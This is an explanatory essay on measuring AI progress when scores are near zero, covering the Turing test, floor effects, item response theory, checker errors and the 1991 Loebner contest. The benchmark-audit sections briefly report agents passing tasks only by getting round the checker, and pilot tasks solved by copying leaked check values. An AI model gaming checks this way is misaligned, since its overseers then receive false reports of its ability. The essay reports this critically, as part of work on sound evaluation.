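# Measuring progress on human-level tasks when scores are near zero: restricted subsets, full tasks and graded series

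## What are human-complete tasks, and what are the three ways of testing them?

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) mostly measure progress by setting a task, scoring several systems on it and tracking the scores over the years. This works well when systems score in the middle of the scale, but badly for tasks that seem to require everything a person can do, because every system fails them for a long time.

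Open-ended conversation is the classic example of a human-complete task. A person may bring up the weather, an arithmetic problem, a childhood memory or a remark from ten minutes earlier, and will soon notice if they are talking to a program that can handle only some of these. For decades, every program failed in this way. The result was the same whether a program lasted two exchanges or six, so the result alone could not show which program was better or whether the field had made progress.

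When systems score near zero on a task, test designers have three main options. They can test only a part of the task that systems can already score on, set the whole task anyway, or build a series of tasks that starts near what systems can do and widens towards the whole task.

### The imitation game

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed conversation as a test for machines in 1950. In his imitation game, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* (2003) describes it, an interrogator puts questions to a person and a machine in another room, knows them only as X and Y, and has to say at the end which is which. The machine tries to pass for the person, and the person tries to help the interrogator get it right. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of making the right identification after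 five minutes. People often treat those figures as the pass mark. But they belong to the prediction, and the current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* treats the percentage, the length of the session and the number of exchanges as settings that an organiser can change. (Blind guessing is right half the time, so a machine that nobody could tell from a person would bring the figure down to 50 percent.)

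In *The Turing Test*, an article for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Proudfoot (2024) explains that Turing took success in the imitation game as sufficient for thinking but not necessary. The game was therefore not a definition of thinking, and a machine could think and still lose. She also contrasts the game with ordinary AI benchmarks, which give every system the same items and typically compare one machine with another. The imitation game compares a machine with a person, so it does not rank two machines that both lose.

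The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that conversation can test a broad range of abilities because the interrogator picks the questions. Over repeated rounds of the imitation game, the questions will touch on arithmetic, the rules of games, national politics and everyday problems, and each of the skills needed to answer them has uses outside the game. This is a good reply to the philosopher Keith Gunderson, who doubted in 1964 that the game was a broad test, because winning at imitation is only one thing an intelligent being can do and thinking involves many. He compared Turing to a salesman who calls a vacuum cleaner "all-purpose" when it only sucks up dust. The reply does depend on interrogators who probe, since five minutes of pleasantries would test very little.

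According to *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a notice from the Cambridge AI research centre CHIA, researchers largely gave up the Turing Test as a formal benchmark years ago, though it still shapes how people talk about general intelligence. The measurement problem is still easiest to see in this test.

### Human-complete tasks and AI-complete problems

A human-complete task is one that seems to need the full range of human ability, so doing it at human level implies broad competence. The full task is such a task with no restrictions on topic, time, tools or judging. In conversation, for example, the full task is to talk about anything for as long as the judge wants, whereas a five-minute chat about gardening covers only part of it.

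The better-known term "AI-complete" has a slightly different meaning from "human-complete". Yampolskiy, in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, cites Wikipedia for the view that Fanya Montalvo proposed the term in the 1980s, and quotes the 1991 edition of the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang. The glossary defines an AI-complete problem as one whose solution presupposes a solution to the problem of building human-level intelligence. Its examples are matching humans at seeing and at understanding and speaking a language. Both had looked like self-contained problems, but every attempt to solve them had failed because of the amount of context they seemed to need.

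Calling a problem "AI-complete" means that solving it would also solve the rest. Calling a task "human-complete" is a weaker claim about what an observer could conclude from seeing a system do the task at human level. The word "seems" in the definition leaves this weaker claim open to revision.

Yampolskiy tries to make the stronger claim exact. He borrows the form of NP-completeness, the theory by which computer scientists show that a large family of hard problems stand or fall together. His starting point is a "human oracle", an imaginary function that takes in a string of text and returns whatever answer any human mind could give. One version pools the best of all human minds, and another averages them. He then calls a problem C AI-complete if it meets two conditions:

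- The human oracle can solve C. (This is what makes it an "AI problem" in his sense.)
- Every other AI problem can be converted into C in polynomial time, meaning that the work of conversion grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input.

The Turing Test meets the first condition more or less by definition, since it requires human-like performance and the oracle supplies it. It meets the second because any problem the oracle can solve can be typed in as a question to the machine, with the oracle's output as the expected answer. Other problems can then be shown to be AI-complete by converting a known AI-complete problem into them. On this account, answering questions is AI-complete, provided that a question may refer back to earlier ones. Understanding speech is too, because text-to-speech software can turn any written question into a spoken one. Programming is classed as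 "AI-hard", meaning at least as hard as the AI-complete problems but outside the class, because no human is known to be able to carry out some programming requests, such as Yampolskiy's example of writing a program that passes the Turing Test. Chess is excluded because a starting position on a standard board can encode only a limited amount of information.

It's a neat construction, but it leaves unproved most of what someone measuring progress would want to know.

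The conversion needs the machine to give the oracle's answer, and in the main version the oracle pools all human minds. In the imitation game, however, a machine only has to match one ordinary person, who can say she has no idea. It could win every time and still be useless on most of the problems the proof gives it. A real test also has a finite number of questions, and generalizing from those to all possible questions is a sampling problem that no conversion can solve.

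The proof also doesn't establish that any problem in the class is difficult. Conversions show that problems are linked, but not that a solution has to be general or that no simple trick would work. (NP-completeness has the same limitation, since nobody has proved that NP-complete problems lack fast solutions, but those problems at least have exact mathematical definitions.) Luis von Ahn and colleagues are more open about this in a 2003 definition that Yampolskiy reviews. They count a problem as hard if no current program solves it and the AI community agrees that finding such a program is hard.

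The formalism also applies only to complete solutions. If a program replies convincingly to a twentieth of the questions an interrogator might ask, the theory doesn't cover which questions those are, whether answering them is useful, or how much progress the program has made.

A task can seem to require general intelligence until somebody builds a machine that does it without any. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, yet IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* remarks that it lacked the general intelligence to play even checkers.

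### The Turing Ratio and task breadth

If the trouble with the imitation game is that it returns only a verdict, an obvious remedy is to ask for a number. Masum, Christensen and Oppacher (2002), in *The Turing Ratio*, put forward a measure of this kind for open-ended tasks. In the journal version, *The Turing Ratio* (2003), they argue that the Turing Test is of limited use for anything whose performance differs substantially from a human's, and propose to compare machine and human performance task by task, up to human level and past it. In its simplest form the comparison is

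R = M / H

where M is the machine's performance on the task and H is human performance on the same task. A value of 1 means parity, and a value of 3 means that the machine does three times as well.

Dividing one performance by another makes sense for words typed per minute. It makes less sense for skill at chess, which has no natural unit. For such cases the authors turn to ratings from pairwise comparison. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, liken these to the international chess ratings. In the standard Elo form of such a system, a player rated A who meets a player rated B can expect to score

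E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

with a win counting as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of ten to one, so a difference in ratings is itself a kind of ratio.

Chess is the best example of the method. A figure in Moravec's *Robot* (1998) shows computer chess rising from a rating of 800 in 1956 to over 2,700, world-champion level, in 1997. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* extends the series to 3,558 in July 2020, though it warns that the sources for the earliest programs do not look very reliable. Under the rating formula, a program rated 800 can expect about one point in 56,000 games against a champion rated 2,700, which nobody could have measured by playing champions. But weak programs can play beginners and one another, so even a program at the bottom of the scale wins some games and gets a meaningful rating.

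Conversation has no such supply of weak opponents. Nearly every adult can be convincingly human in a typed exchange, so a poor program loses to all of them. When one side never scores, the formula puts no upper limit on the gap in ratings, so the results look the same whether the gap is large or enormous. Judges could compare two programs directly and say which seemed more human, but that wouldn't show how far either was from a person.

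The plain ratio fares no better near zero. If M is 0, so is R, for every program and every year. The structure of the game also pushes M down, since a single bad reply can expose the machine. Suppose, crudely, that a conversation has ten replies, that each is acceptable with probability p independently of the others, and that the judge rejects the machine at the first unacceptable one. The machine then survives with probability p^10:

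| Share of acceptable replies | Chance of surviving ten |
|---|---|
| 20% | about 1 in 10 million |
| 40% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

A program that improves from 20 to 40 percent has doubled the quality of its replies, but it would still score zero in any contest of realistic size. The much smaller improvement from 90 to 95 percent would be obvious to everyone. Real judges forgive some slips, so the true curve is presumably gentler, but it would have to be much gentler for early progress to show up.

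Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford made a related complaint in 1995, that the test can detect only complete success. They said a man who failed to seem feminine in a tenth of what he said would almost always lose a version of the game in which he had to pass for a woman. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that this depends on the number of questions, and that judges could give probabilities instead of a yes or no. On the same crude model, he has a 59 percent chance of getting through five answers and a 4 percent chance of getting through thirty. Both points seem right, but they help most with a contestant who is already nearly good enough, because a judge who is rightly certain after two replies will also put the probability at zero.

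The other half of the proposal is task breadth. Masum and his co-authors want to weight each ratio by the frequency and importance of the task it measures, and they offer doing well at a broad range of tasks as an empirical definition of intelligence. One simple way to write this is a weighted average,

B = Σ wᵢRᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where Rᵢ is the ratio on task i and wᵢ is its frequency multiplied by its importance. The same idea works inside a single task, where breadth means how much of the full task's range of situations a test covers. Say that people chat about the weather fifty times as often as they ask what dose of a medicine is safe. By frequency alone, a program that can only discuss the weather looks fairly capable. If a safe answer about the dose matters a hundred times as much, the medical question carries twice the weight of the weather and the same program looks poor. The result depends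 heavily on who sets the weights, and Legg and Hutter thought the approach incomplete for want of a way to choose the tasks and weigh them.

Weighting also doesn't help when a system scores zero on every task, because the average is zero whatever the weights. In the same 2007 survey, Legg and Hutter observed that machines were so far from passing an unrestricted Turing Test that the test could give researchers little guidance, and that almost nobody was working towards it.

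### Restricted subset, full task and graded series

The three designs differ in what they do about that zero.

A restricted subset is a part of the full task, chosen so that current systems can score on it. In a conversation test, for example, the organisers might announce one topic in advance and tell the judges to keep to it. The first competition for the Loebner Prize, a contest for conversation programs, was a restricted test of this sort, as the title *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1993) indicates. Organisers can also restrict the time, the tools or what judges may ask. Lowering the pass mark does not create a restricted subset, because the machine still faces the same conversations.

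Testing on the full task means leaving the conversation unrestricted. Judges raise any topic they like and continue until they have made up their minds, and the organisers report how often they mistook the machine for the person. Because the test covers the whole task, a high score would be strong evidence that a machine can do it. But machines would score zero at first, possibly for decades.

A graded series is an ordered set of tasks running from what systems can nearly do now towards the full task. It is a nested series if each task contains the one before it and the last is the full task: T₁ ⊂ T₂ ⊂ … ⊂ Tₙ. For conversation, a nested series might run like this:

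1. Exchanges of up to a minute about the weather.
2. Exchanges of up to five minutes about everyday life, weather included.
3. Exchanges of up to an hour about everyday life, work and the news.
4. Conversation on any subject, for as long as the judge wants.

In a graded series, the best systems at any given time should be partway through, and the organisers report how far each has got. A restricted subset amounts to the first step of such a series only if there is a plan for widening it.

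People have proposed graded series for conversation before. *A ladder to human-comparable intelligence* (2018) sets out a sequence of levels for artificial agents, the last of which is being indistinguishable from a human in Turing's sense. Legg and Hutter describe the HAL project at the company Artificial Intelligence NV, which aimed to give programs a language age using measures that psychologists had developed for children, such as vocabulary size and length of utterance. They also describe IBM's Joshua Blue project, whose first goal was a "toddler Turing test" in which the machine has to pass for a young child. Children give a poor program weak human opponents to be compared with, which adult conversation lacks. A series built this way is graded but not nested, because a machine that passes for a two-year-old has to fail at things that a machine passing for an adult has to get right.

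## Why does a score near zero say so little?

If a conversation program fools none of 50 judges, the natural estimate of its success rate is zero, but other rates fit the result too. A program that fools one judge in a hundred on average would fool none of the 50 about 60 percent of the time, and one that fools one in fifty would do so about 36 percent of the time. The test therefore can't reliably distinguish either program from one that never fools anyone. This loss of information at the bottom of a scale is called the floor effect.

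### Zero successes in 50 attempts

Medical researchers have the same problem when a small trial of a new drug turns up no side effects. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the highest rate that such a result still allows. If each attempt succeeds with probability π, independently of the others, then all n attempts fail with probability (1 − π)^n. Setting that equal to 5 percent and solving for π gives a 95 percent upper bound:

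π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 50 attempts, the bound is 5.8 percent. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the "rule of three" as a shortcut for samples above 30. This rule approximates the bound as 3/n, which gives 6 percent here. So after 50 failures, the program might have no ability at all or might succeed as often as about once in 17 attempts.

A zero is still good evidence against high ability. A program that fools one judge in five would fail 50 times running only about once in 70,000 tests. What a zero can't do is separate one low rate from another, as Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out for safety tests in which the rare event is a harmful output. The method is to ask how much more probable the run of zeros is under one rate than under the other. For 50 failures and rates of 1 percent and 0.5 percent, the ratio is

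(0.99 / 0.995)^50 ≈ 0.78

Someone who first thought the two rates equally likely should now give the higher one a 44 percent probability, down from 50. Even halving the odds on the higher rate would take 138 failures in a row.

### Attempts needed to compare two systems

The usual way to plan a comparison is to fix two error rates in advance. A 5 percent two-sided test raises a false alarm one time in twenty when the systems are equally good, and 80 percent power means that it detects a real difference of the planned size four times in five. *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026) gives the standard approximation for the number of attempts per system:

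n ≈ 2(1.96 + 0.84)² × μ(1 − μ) / δ²

Here μ is the average of the two success rates and δ is the difference between them. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to the two error rates.

Distinguishing a score of 10 percent from one of 20 percent (μ = 0.15, δ = 0.1) takes about 200 attempts per system. Distinguishing 0.5 percent from 1 percent (μ = 0.0075, δ = 0.005) takes about 4,700, even though one system is twice as good as the other in both cases. With five-minute conversations, the second comparison would take nearly 800 hours of judging for two programs.

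The expected numbers of successes are similar in the two comparisons, at 20 versus 40 in the easy one and about 23 versus 47 in the hard one. Detecting a doubling of the success rate takes a few dozen successes however rare they are, so halving the success rates doubles the number of attempts needed. A contest with 50 judges could not realistically collect that many successes from programs that score near zero.

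All of this assumes that attempts are independent. Fifty runs of one task mostly measure ability on that task, so they can't replace runs of fifty different tasks if the aim is to measure ability across the whole range.

### How steady improvement stays hidden

Sampling error would matter less if scores rose in line with ability, but on long tasks they often don't. A system that gets each step right with probability p has a p^t chance of completing t steps without a mistake, as with the ten-reply conversation in the last section. This formula assumes that p stays the same throughout, the steps are independent, and the system never corrects itself (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*).

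For a task of ten steps the results are as follows.

| Reliability of each step | Success on the whole task | Expected successes in 50 attempts | Chance that all 50 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.05 | 95% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 70% | 3% | 1.4 | 24% |
| 80% | 11% | 5.4 | 0.3% |
| 90% | 35% | 17 | practically none |

If a system's step reliability rose by ten points a year, a research group testing it with 50 attempts each year would most likely see a score of zero in both of the first two years, and then an apparent breakthrough in the last two. A later section covers the scoring of milestones and the separate dispute over whether sudden jumps on real benchmarks happen this way.

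Longer tasks make the effect more extreme. Sinha and colleagues derive that success falls to a given level s after ln(s)/ln(p) steps, where p is the chance of getting each step right. A system with 90 percent reliability per step drops below an even chance of success at step 7, one with 99 percent at step 69, and one with 99.9 percent at step 693. On a task of 700 steps, the 99 percent system succeeds about once in 1,100 attempts and the 99.9 percent system about half the time. A system can therefore score near zero on such a task while doing almost every step correctly.

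### When steps are linked or errors can be repaired

Real systems depart from this model in both directions. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a list of words, each paired with a number, then supplied one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best in this set-up, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes as the number of planted errors rose. Models that reasoned at length before answering didn't show this effect.

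Under all-or-nothing scoring, the extra mistakes don't lower the score, because the task has already failed at the first one. They matter when a system could still recover. In the experiment, the models had the plan and all the information they needed but failed to carry the plan out, so failure on a long task doesn't necessarily mean that a model can't work out a plan.

Correlation between steps can also raise the score. Suppose a system gets 95 percent of steps right on half the tasks in a test and 45 percent on the other half. Its average step reliability is 70 percent, so the simple model would predict success on 3 percent of ten-step tasks. The system would actually succeed on 30 percent, nearly all of them from the first half. A test with a wide mix of tasks is therefore less likely to give every system a score of zero than a test whose tasks are all equally hard.

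Correcting mistakes also helps a great deal. If a system gets each step right with probability p, and notices and corrects a fraction r of its mistakes, its effective reliability per step is p + (1 − p)r. When p is 70 percent, correcting half the mistakes raises this to 85 percent, and the chance of completing a ten-step task rises from about 3 percent to about 20 percent.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by groups of AI agents, which are language models that work through a task by using tools over many steps. The original error typically entered less than a fifth of the way through a run. In 72 percent of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in most of those cases no agent acted on it. None of the responses removed the faulty information or plan. However, the sample excludes any run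 in which an agent repaired its mistake and went on to succeed, and the study relied on a language model to label the runs. It gives a good picture of how failures unfold, but no estimate of r.

Some researchers have tried to infer how the risk of failure changes during a task from how success rates fall as tasks get longer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that agents face a roughly constant risk of failure for every minute the task would take a person, and took this as a sign that they recover badly from mistakes. In 2026 he concluded instead that the risk probably declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that curves of success rate against task length can't establish a decline, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant risk, can produce exactly the same curve as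 a risk that falls during every task.

Repeated runs provide some of the missing information. If a system succeeds half the time on tasks of a certain length, it may always solve half of them and never the other half, or it may have a 50 percent chance on each task. With two runs per task, both would succeed 50 percent of the time in the first case and 25 percent in the second. Zhao uses this difference to study how risk changes within a task, but has to rely on assumptions that can't be verified from the data.

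### How much information one item carries

Specialists in educational testing have a standard way to describe a question that is too hard for the people taking it. In item response theory, each test-taker has an ability θ and each question or task, called an item, has a difficulty b. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, apply the two-parameter logistic version to language models. The probability of a correct answer is

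P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The parameter a, called discrimination, sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. A test-taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. Hernández-Orallo (2018) points out in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* that difficulty also depends on the threshold for a pass, and makes no sense until someone sets one.

The model comes with a measure of how much one response tells an examiner about θ, known as Fisher information:

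I = a²P(1 − P)

P(1 − P) is largest when P is one half, where it equals 0.25. When P is 1 percent, it is 0.0099, about one twenty-fifth as much. At that level an examiner already expects a failure, and so learns almost nothing from seeing one.

Information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total. With a = 1, a hundred well-matched items give a standard error of 0.2. A hundred items that the system passes 1 percent of the time give a standard error of about 1, and it would take about 2,500 such items to bring it down to 0.2. If the system fails every item, the likelihood keeps rising as θ falls, so the best-fitting ability is minus infinity. Analysts can get a finite estimate by assuming a prior distribution of abilities, as Hofmann and colleagues do, but any two systems that fail the same items will then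 get the same estimate.

In practice, many items hardly distinguish one system from another. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) started from 5,255 items and found that many revealed little about a given model because nearly every model passed them or nearly every model failed them. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) found that this problem was worst for the weakest and strongest models, although part of it came from treating uncertain difficulty estimates as exact.

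Hofmann and colleagues choose test items to suit the model. After each answer, their method updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the remaining item that is most informative at that level. In a simulated training run on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the most useful items went from very easy to very hard as training progressed. On MMLU, another benchmark, the method gave steadier and more valid results than random selection while using one fiftieth as many items.

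This is a strong argument for matching tests to the systems that take them, but it works only if the pool contains items of the right difficulty. An unrestricted conversation test has no easy version. The method also needs earlier results from which to estimate difficulty, and an item that everyone has failed sets no upper limit on that estimate. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) filters out such items when fitting its model. The logistic curve also assumes that the probability of success approaches 1 as ability increases. A broken item that nobody could pass violates that assumption, but its record of failures looks the same as that of a very hard item.

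### False passes near zero

So far the grading has been perfect. Now let a checker wrongly pass 1 percent of failed attempts and accept every genuine success. If the true success rate is 0.5 percent, then out of 100,000 attempts:

- 500 are genuine successes.
- 99,500 are failures, of which the checker passes 995.

If the true success rate is 0.5 percent and the checker wrongly passes about 1 percent of failed attempts, the recorded score is about 1.5 percent, and two thirds of the recorded successes are false. If the true success rate were 20 percent, fewer than 4 in every 100 successes recorded by the same checker would be false, and few people would notice.

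This flaw also makes it harder to compare two systems. True rates of 0.5 and 1 percent are recorded as about 1.5 and 2 percent, so the better system appears to succeed only a third more often instead of twice as often. By the sample-size formula above, detecting the difference then takes about 11,000 attempts per system instead of 4,700. For true rates of 10 and 20 percent, the same flaw raises the requirement only from about 200 attempts to about 213.

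Marking genuine successes as failures distorts a comparison between systems less than marking failures as successes. A checker that rejects a tenth of all genuine successes lowers a score of 0.5 percent to 0.45 percent, and it lowers every system's score by the same proportion.

A false-pass rate of 1 percent is also hard to rule out, since the rule of three applies to checkers too. An organiser who gives a checker 300 wrong answers and sees it reject them all has shown only that the rate is probably below 1 percent. Some checkers have much higher false-pass rates. *FDE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can configure software for deployment, describes an audit which found that its early task descriptions contained 58 of the 61 values the hidden checks tested for. A program with no intelligence solved the pilot tasks by copying those values, which made the pilot results worthless.

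### Four causes of a zero

Even a perfectly measured zero would not show why the system fails. The system may lack all the abilities the task needs, lack just one, or have them all but use them unreliably. The test or its set-up may also be faulty. Each of these causes calls for a different response.

A program with no relevant ability fails the easier versions of a task as well as the full one. A conversation program that answers every remark with a line about the weather, for example, won't do much better with shorter conversations or less demanding judges.

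A much better system can get the same score if it lacks one ability the task requires. If a system does nine steps of a ten-step task with 99 percent reliability each but can't do the tenth, it scores zero. If it became as reliable on the tenth step as on the others, it would score about 90 percent. Something similar happens in *EmbodiedLab* (2026), a benchmark in which agents use a robot arm to make laboratory measurements. Some runs produced an accurate result and failed only because the arm then put a part back in the wrong place or knocked one over.

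Most cases are less clear-cut. *STAGE-Claw* (2026), which gives agents office chores involving calendars, notes and email, found failed, missing or misdirected changes to those tools in 95.4 percent of unsuccessful runs, often after plausible intermediate work. But three quarters of the unsuccessful runs also had format errors, and a run could have several faults at once, so correcting those changes alone might not have made many of the runs succeed.

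Low reliability shows up when a system repeats the same task. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on a benchmark of 500 software problems. One agent solved 34.4 percent of the problems in a single attempt. From the ten runs, they estimated that it would solve 52.9 percent at least once in five attempts and 15.5 percent in all five. If the agent had an independent 34.4 percent chance of solving each problem on every attempt, those figures would have been about 88 percent and 0.5 percent. So chance decided many of the results but far from all of them, and the agent would have failed nearly half the problems in all five attempts.

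Repeating a task can also reveal ability when scores are near zero. A system with a 3 percent chance of success on a task will succeed at least once in a hundred attempts about 95 percent of the time. But with the checker described above, which wrongly passes 1 percent of failed attempts, a system that can't do the task at all will also record at least one pass 63 percent of the time. Somebody therefore has to inspect the passes by hand before they count as evidence of ability.

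For faults in the test itself, the best recent evidence comes from Terminal-Bench 3, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out on a computer's command line. Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, audited the record of its construction, which covers 639 scored tasks. On 125 of them, no agent had managed an honest pass. The audit sorted these as follows:

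- 78 had a reference solution that passed, no evidence that an agent could cheat the checker, and no infrastructure problem large enough to explain most of the failures.
- 14 had a reference solution that itself failed.
- 8 owed at least half of their failed attempts to infrastructure.
- 4 were passable only by getting round the checker.
- 21 lacked enough evidence to show that any solution would pass.

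At least 26 of the 125 zeros, about a fifth, came with a documented fault. Agents scored 0 percent on both iron-codex and pipeline-tied-weights, but for different reasons. On iron-codex, they failed 33 times, typically after producing hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), while the reference solution passed. On pipeline-tied-weights, all 18 attempts crashed before the agent had done any real work.

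The record includes proposed tasks that reviewers later rejected, so the share of faulty zeros in a finished benchmark may well be lower. But the 78 remaining tasks are not all proven hard. For 53 of them, the evidence of solvability is a single run of the reference solution, and a working solution doesn't show that agents failed at the part that was meant to be difficult. For this reason, *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide for people who build such tests, advises reading the logs of failed attempts. If a task is supposed to be hard for one reason and every attempt fails for another, either the task or the claim about its difficulty has to change.

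Human readers can also miss faults of this kind. The collections that Wang and colleagues studied included 58 failed runs by a team of agents led by a coordinator. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinator, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The people who had earlier labelled those runs mostly blamed one of the other agents.

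## What does success on a restricted part of the task show?

Scores on a restricted subset can rank programs on that part of the task. Drawing a conclusion about the whole task requires a further inference, and the first Loebner Prize contest illustrates how that inference can go wrong.

### The first Loebner contest

Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, set up the prize. The psychologist Robert Epstein organised the first contest, which took place at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991. According to Shieber, a computer scientist who served as one of the referees, the prize committee realised early on that no program of the day had the slightest chance in an unrestricted Turing Test. It therefore added two rules:

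- Each program and each human contestant had one announced topic, and the judges had to keep to it.
- The judges had to talk as they would to another person, without "trickery or guile".

The entrants chose their own topics. The committee recruited judges through a newspaper advertisement and picked people with no special expertise in computer science.

Six programs took part. Four people were supposed to compete alongside them, but trouble with rented equipment reduced the number to two, and the late start cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven. Each of the ten judges talked to all eight contestants, ranked them from least to most human-like, and drew a line in the ranking between those they thought were machines and those they thought were people. The $1,500 prize went to the program with the best average rank. This was a sensible way to handle the floor effect,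 because ranks can separate programs even if no judge mistakes any of them for a person.

Both people had better average ranks than all six programs. The best program was PC Therapist, by Joseph Weintraub, which five of the ten judges took for human. Its topic was "whimsical conversation", and *AI Magazine* printed the winning session as Weintraub (1992), *Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies Turing Test Transcript for Terminal 5*. A program that discussed troubled relationships fooled two judges, one that posed as a seven-year-old fooled one, and the other three fooled nobody. In total, the judges mistook a program for a person in eight of 60 judgements, or 13 percent.

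The judges also mistook people for programs. By Shieber's count, three of them took Cynthia Clay, who was there to talk about Shakespeare, for a machine, at least one of them because she seemed to know too much. *Turing Test, Etc* (Seibel, 1992) puts the number at two, as does a message from Epstein that Shieber quotes. Three errors in 20 judgements would be 15 percent, about the rate at which the judges misjudged programs.

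Some of these errors came from the scoring. The organisers had told the judges that at least two contestants were human. Only two people were left in the contest, so a judge who classed one of them as a machine had to class a program as human to reach two. Epstein accepted that this could have forced a judge to misclassify a program in two cases.

Half the judges mistook PC Therapist for a human, well above the 30 percent in Turing's prediction. Weintraub advertised it as the first program to pass the Turing Test. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who headed the prize committee, threatened legal action, and Weintraub apparently dropped the claim.

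### Whimsical conversation and PARRY

PC Therapist used methods recognisable from ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's remarks back into questions. When one judge mentioned the bad weather and asked for a joke, PC Therapist produced a stock line about the weather. It then repeated the judge's sentence, with the pronouns swapped, after the words "Why do you need to tell me". When a judge ended a remark with "aren't you?", the same trick produced gibberish.

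Replies like these would have exposed a program that was supposed to discuss Burgundy wines, but they were on topic in whimsical conversation. Shieber points out that whimsy is a style, not a subject, so no reply, however senseless, could count as a failure. When the program occasionally said something apt, a judge could take it as a sign of wit.

The ban on trickery removed most of the remaining checks. At the press conference, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have unmasked his own program. Weintraub suggested typing nonsense to see whether it came back later, then asking the same question several times, but both would have broken the rules. The judges also weren't demanding. Seibel reports that the organisers had applicants chat with ELIZA on a laptop with no wires connecting it to anything, and that more than half of them said it was a person.

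Shieber named Weintraub's strategy "PARRY's finesse", after a program by the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby that simulated a paranoid patient. PARRY searched each remark for words and phrases it classed as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. It then adjusted three numbers representing fear, anger and mistrust, and picked a reply from lists its programmers had written. If it recognised nothing, it asked what the interviewer meant, carried on with the current topic or brought up a new one. A psychiatrist might well expect this from a paranoid patient, though it would seem odd from most people.

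In *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews...* (1972), Colby and Hilf had eight psychiatrists each interview a patient and the program by teletype. They mailed pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists and 100 computer scientists and asked which interview was with the program. Among those who replied, 21 of 41 psychiatrists and 32 of 67 computer scientists were right. Both results are consistent with guessing, although with so few replies the true rate for psychiatrists could have been anywhere from about 36 to 66 percent.

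The interviewers did not know that one of their patients was a program. Colby and Hilf withheld this to avoid irrelevant questions, but those questions would have exposed PARRY. The judges read the interviews but could not ask questions themselves. Colby and Hilf wrote that PARRY would fail a stricter test in which experts in both psychiatry and computing conducted the interviews. Weizenbaum mockingly announced a perfect model of a patient who never responds, noting that it would run on a typewriter with no computer attached.

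In both cases the restriction narrowed what a program had to deal with and also changed what counted as a bad reply. It helped an honest program surprisingly little. Shieber explains this by distinguishing a domain, such as finance, from a task, such as withdrawing money from an account. The committee limited the domain but left the task, holding a conversation, unchanged. He compares this to asking Charles Babbage for a calculating engine that only has to multiply even numbers, which would have been no easier to build.

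It was also hard to decide which questions fell within the domain. The referees and the committee debated whether a question about marmosets in the Washington zoo would count as a question about Washington. During the contest, a judge asked Clay why people called the politician Mario Cuomo "Hamlet on the Hudson", and the referees could not tell whether the conversation was still about Shakespeare.

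### Three premises

How much can success on a part tell anyone about the whole if there is no other information? Suppose that the part covers a share c of the situations in the full task, and that a system succeeds in a share s of the part. Its success rate on the full task, S, then lies between two limits:

cs ≤ S ≤ cs + (1 − c)

S is at its lower limit if the system fails everywhere outside the part, and at its upper limit if it succeeds everywhere outside it. If the part covers 5 percent of the full task and the system succeeds on 90 percent of that part, S could be anything from 4.5 to 99.5 percent.

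To narrow this down, someone has to add premises. The usual argument needs three:

1. The part is representative of the whole.
2. The system succeeds on the part by using abilities that the whole requires.
3. Those abilities extend to the situations outside the part.

If a restricted subset were a random sample of the full task, success on it would be enough to estimate success on the full task. A system that succeeded in 90 percent of 60 randomly drawn situations would have a true success rate of roughly 80 to 95 percent, whatever method it used. But a random sample is as hard as the full task, so a system that scores zero on one will score about zero on the other. Organisers choose a restricted subset because systems can score on it, so its difficulty is unrepresentative. At most, they can hope that it requires the same abilities as the rest of the task.

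What success on a restricted task shows depends on how the system succeeds. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern (2012) discuss captchas, the distorted characters that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Captchas separated people from machines very well at the time, but the authors could imagine a digit classifier, trained on an enormous database of distorted digits, that did as well as people and could do nothing else. A person's success on a narrow test is a clue to much wider abilities because people read captchas with the same eyes and brain that they use for everything else. In a machine, the narrow skill may not be connected to wider ones.

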